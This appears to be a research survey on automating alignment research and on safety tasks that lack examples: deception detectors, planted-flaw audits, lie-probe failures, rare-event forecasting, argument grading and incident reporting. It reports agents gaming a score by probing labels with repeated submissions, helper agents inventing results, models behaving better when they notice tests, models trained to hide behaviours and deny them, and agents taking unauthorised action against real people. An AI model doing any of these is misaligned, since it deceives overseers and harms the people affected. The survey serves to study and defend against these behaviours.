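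The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting score, so an agent could work out the correct label for an example by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose or fell. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. On programming tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test such methods on completely new datasets.

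This experiment needed correct labels to calculate the score. In the situation it imitates, people would have no such labels, so the agents would have no score to raise. The experiment is therefore a clear example of a proxy in Bowkis and colleagues' sense. The agents did extremely well on it, but someone still has to judge how far results from a small model learning from an even smaller one apply to people supervising a superintelligent system.

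Automated experiments may at least supply the missing records of failed attempts, because agents log every failure by default. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to train later agents. The 1,601 short papers that Chen and colleagues' agents wrote before seeing their results would suit this well, because each one records a plan, without a prediction, that can be matched with a score. Such logs could teach an agent which ideas tend to work on measurable problems, though they don't record whether those problems were worth solving.

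### Is open-ended capabilities research any easier?

The small amount of direct evidence suggests that agents are bad at both open-ended capabilities research and open-ended alignment research. If they were good at the first and bad at the second, alignment would fall behind quickly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. One paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about a more general technical question, how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. The original authors rejected the agents' work on both questions.

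The two agents failed in similar ways, each ending its search for ideas early. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and settled on one after five. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and did not look for another, although it had 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from records of people, who work far more slowly, so the misjudgment may itself reflect a gap in their training data.

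On tasks with a score, agents do well in both fields. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at making a small language model train faster. Combined with Anthropic's experiments, this gives a simple picture:

| | Work with an automatic score | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | agents beat the human baselines on seven failures and on weak-to-strong training | rejected, 2 out of 6 |
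| Capabilities and general AI research | agents beat human experts at speeding up training | rejected, 1 out of 6 |

The right-hand column has only one paper in each row, which is too few to interpret the difference between the two scores. Scores differ much more between columns than between rows, which suggests that the lack of a score matters more than whether the subject is alignment. To that extent, the claim that alignment is especially hard to automate looks weaker.

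The results also bear on the fear that agents will produce convincing but wrong research. The agents' papers fooled nobody, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' view that people can still catch many of today's errors, but it does not test what they expect from more capable agents.

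Even if agents are equally bad at open-ended work in both fields, capabilities research may need less of it. It may be able to go a long way by raising scores, though Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on anything else. Scores are also better evidence of progress in capabilities research. When OpenAI's pretraining loss falls faster than before, the company knows that its models have become better at prediction, whatever the cause. Alignment researchers' nearest equivalent is an automated audit such as Petri. Leike calls such audits the best measure available but "very imperfect", partly because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic found that one training dataset had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed the dataset.

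Companies also have commercial reasons to build AI that can judge research, in medicine and engineering as well as in AI itself. Carlsmith expects alignment research to benefit from this work, but he worries that the benefit may come late. Companies may first automate the parts of capabilities research that can be scored, and learn to automate harder judgements only once they have much more powerful systems. Alignment researchers would then have less time to use the help, and the systems providing it would be harder to trust.

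## Which other safety tasks lack examples, and can the examples be made?

Anthropic's automated researchers could work on deception because benchmarks for it already existed. Those benchmarks measure whether a model's answers are misleading, but people who supervise a capable model also need to know whether it is misleading them on purpose. Examples of deliberate deception are scarce because each one needs a reliable label for the model's intent. Forecasting rare disasters, judging philosophical arguments and learning from serious AI incidents also lack examples, for other reasons. Researchers can make examples for some of these tasks, but skills learned from them may not carry over to real cases.

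### Lies, reflexes and role-play

Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to building deception detectors is a lack of trustworthy examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, but a dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. For every example, researchers have to do careful work to tell which of these a model resembles, varying the situation to see whether its behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

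Many studies get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional role. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, including "My voice is steady and firm". When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats the scene as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise after being told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

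If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive, that can settle whether the model was deceiving. But examples labelled this way include only the deception that models put into words, so a detector trained on them might learn to recognise talk of deceiving rather than deception itself. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought models might not yet deceive strategically in ordinary use. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes several incidents since then in which agents tried to mislead people, but these are far too few to train on, and their causes are often open to dispute.

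### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by training a model to have a flaw they have chosen. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They trained each behaviour into some copies with 3,000 conversations that displayed it, and into others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models admitting the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

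An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses at its flaw. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, a second model that wrote many varied prompts. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less on models trained on conversations. How well an auditing method scores therefore depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. Real flaws usually arise by accident during ordinary training, and it is unclear which kind of planted flaw they resemble more.

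The planted flaw may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models that used a smaller base model than Llama. Under conditions set in advance, each model had to show its flaw in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the untrained model did. Only seven met both conditions. Beliefs are even harder to confirm. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

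### Do artificial lies prepare a detector for real ones?

Hollinsworth and colleagues collected statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so they could label falsehoods without judging the model's intent. For example, a model might tell the user that a test passed after a program reported that it failed. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a falsehood. About three quarters of the transcripts consist of older material with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they describe the dataset as largely artificial.

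They used it to train probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its words. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 50% for random guessing.

One test used practice tasks with planted misbehaviour. AI agents worked on ordinary assignments, and in some runs they were also told to complete a hidden second task. Over 700 runs in 14 scenarios, the best AUC was 98.7%. The probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000, so more artificial conversations did help, even in a quite different setting. But the agents misbehaved because they were told to, so the doubt about role-play remains. Such tasks also can't include kinds of mistake that nobody has thought of.

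A harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so a detector could not rely on the words alone. The probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the last model did not believe it had the goal, since the AUC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. That explanation is reasonable, and they investigated it in several ways, but if researchers can blame any failure on the test model's beliefs, planted flaws become a weak test of a detector. A simple comparison of how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked about its honesty did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8%.

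Other detectors have performed poorly in new settings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, true answers always followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant and false ones an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

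Many of the probes had learned to detect things that happened to accompany lies in their training data, such as disobeying an instruction. More training data did not prevent this. The probe with the most, almost 130,000 responses, kept its AUC of 0.90 when the instruction changed, but scored only 0.03 in a test where the true answers broke a formatting rule and the false ones followed it. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a simple probe on facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, including cases where the false answer followed the instruction. This probe scored 0.98 in both versions of the character test. A few well-chosen contrasts can therefore matter more than tens of thousands of similar examples, though the researchers expect that other misleading cues remain.

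### When most alarms are false

Even a detector that carries over well can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive transcripts, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and is used where one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. The share of its alarms that are right is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where s is the share of true cases it catches, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of transcripts that are deceptive. A million transcripts would give:

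| | Transcripts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or 0.9%. The detector is still useful, because reviewers can find 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading about 10,000 instead of a million. But one alarm would hardly justify withdrawing a model. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. In one of their best results, Hollinsworth and colleagues caught 94% of false denials with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If real cases were as rare as in the example, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

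A few dozen real examples are too few to verify such rates. If a detector catches 27 of 30 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 73% to 98%. The 30 cases would also have to be typical of future ones, and 30 lies by one model in similar situations might reveal little about its successor.

Researchers have to measure a detector's false-alarm rate on honest transcripts, because real cases of deception can't be used to measure it. If the detector raises no alarms on n honest transcripts, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would therefore take around 33,000 honest transcripts without a single alarm. A company could collect 33,000 transcripts in a day, but about three of them would probably be deceptive, and someone would have to find those three without using the detector being tested.

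### Forecasting events that have hardly ever happened

Forecasts of disasters are difficult to check because few disasters have occurred. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%. The chance of 20 years without one is 0.99^20, or 82%, if the first is right, and 0.95^20, or 36%, if the second is. Twenty years without the catastrophe would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 2.3. Training a model on those years would make its forecasts worse, because it would score best by always giving the catastrophe a probability of zero.

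Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI forecasters will earn trust through a strong general record. Historical questions could build such a record quickly, because a developer could train a model on text that ends in, say, 2015, ask it thousands of questions about elections, prices and wars in the following years, and score the answers at once. The training text would have to exclude later information, such as a page dated 2014 but edited in 2016. Question writers also know what happened, so they may ask about the surprises that occurred and forget the many that could have occurred but didn't.

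Success on ordinary questions wouldn't show that a model can forecast rare events. A better test would hold back a whole class of fairly rare events from training, such as bank failures, and compare the model's forecasts with how often they happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 such events a 1% chance, about 10 should occur if the forecasts were accurate, and anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. The test could detect forecasts that were off by a factor of five, but not ones that were off by a third. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no positive examples in the historical record.

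Some forecasts are recognisably bad before anyone knows the outcome. For example, the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance that the first one does. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with nearly 14,000 such rules about a model's stated probabilities and preferences, 567 of which the researchers checked themselves. Breaking these rules is good evidence of poor reasoning, but following them is much weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still far too optimistic.

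### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophical questions, and many questions about AI strategy, have no agreed answers to train on. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, try to avoid this problem by grading arguments. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is irrelevant or confused.

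One text in their dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what she believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave at least 0.95 to a critique that the second premise contains the moral claim, since "all of her beliefs" includes her moral ones.

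The first version had 951 rated critiques. By August 2026 there were 1,461, with 2,140 ratings. A short critique takes five to 15 minutes to rate, so at ten minutes each the ratings took about 360 hours of expert work, not counting long texts or discussions. For 52 critiques, four to six people rated independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, after which only three large disagreements remained. Their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, where zero means perfect agreement. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

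This is good evidence that experts can grade arguments more consistently than one might expect. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. People in a small group could also agree with each other while making the same mistakes, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe for alignment research.

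*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred critiques with these ratings and tested it on others. They repeated this with five different divisions of the data, and error fell every time. Training closed about half the gap between the small model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model scored 29% of the model-written critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless at 0.9 or more. The trained model scored none of them that high.

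The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrases. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with two of the five trained models doing worse than the untrained one. Longer training on one of the other three divisions lowered the error further in both English and Mandarin. These tests show that the skill carries over to new wording and new critiques, but not whether it carries over to questions outside the collection or to the judgement of other experts. The researchers have yet to test whether a model trained to satisfy this judge would write better arguments, and they expect it to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

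General progress in AI may make the dataset's advantage temporary. Cooper and colleagues report that scores on their combined index, which gives the rated arguments a weight of 60%, have risen steadily since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues guess that models will begin to reach the ceiling for judging arguments within about a year. The dataset is available only on request, according to Epoch AI, so AI companies have probably made most of this progress without it.

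### Recording research as it happens

Ratings can teach a model to recognise a good argument, but they don't show how a researcher arrives at one. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoided written-out expert reasoning partly because it takes much more effort to produce than a score. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest saving the notes and conversations that researchers produce anyway, and organising the work with standard templates so it is easier to learn from.

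They report no experiment. The nearest evidence is from robotics, where Xiaomi's recordings of people using grippers helped its robots complete many more tasks. In research, though, nobody can tell from a recording whether a decision was right. Suppose 100 alignment researchers each abandon an idea every two weeks. A year of recordings would contain about 2,600 abandoned ideas, some of which would have worked with another month's effort. The recordings wouldn't show which ones, because nobody continued working on them. Researchers could return to a random sample of 50 abandoned ideas and pursue them further. That would take a lot of work, but it would supply some of the missing labels, and a model trained on the other recordings might be able to predict which ideas were worth revisiting.

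### Incidents that never reach a database

Serious AI incidents can supply real examples, but only if somebody reports them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and classify it as relevant. If 70% of the remaining incidents passed each step, only 12% (0.7^6) would reach the database.

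The incidents that do get recorded are also unrepresentative. Sudden, dramatic harm to a well-off English speaker is more likely to be recorded than a case that security services keep quiet. Incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. Some of what a model learned from these records would therefore reflect journalists' interests rather than the causes of harm.

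Developers don't always know about their own incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan for misbehaviour by its agents missed one of four incidents, and that OpenAI expected a review of its agents' logs to take months. The UK's AI Security Institute discovered an incident of its own on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A published account like this is valuable, but statistically it counts as roughly one case, however many steps the agents took.

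New laws will produce more reports. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. But under California's law, deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly every incident it examined appears to fall outside California's definition.

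Many other countries have no such rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend serious-incident reporting, and 78 places where it confirmed that none existed. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions in the areas of AI governance the paper covers, but only two on reporting serious incidents. Reports made to a regulator in confidence also can't be used for training or testing unless researchers get access to them.

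*Deviant Machines* calls for a count of the cases that safeguards contained as well as those they failed to stop. Such a count would also help a developer work out what share of its detector's alarms are correct, which it can't do without knowing how often cases occur. The earlier calculation used an invented rate of one case in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 100, almost half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.
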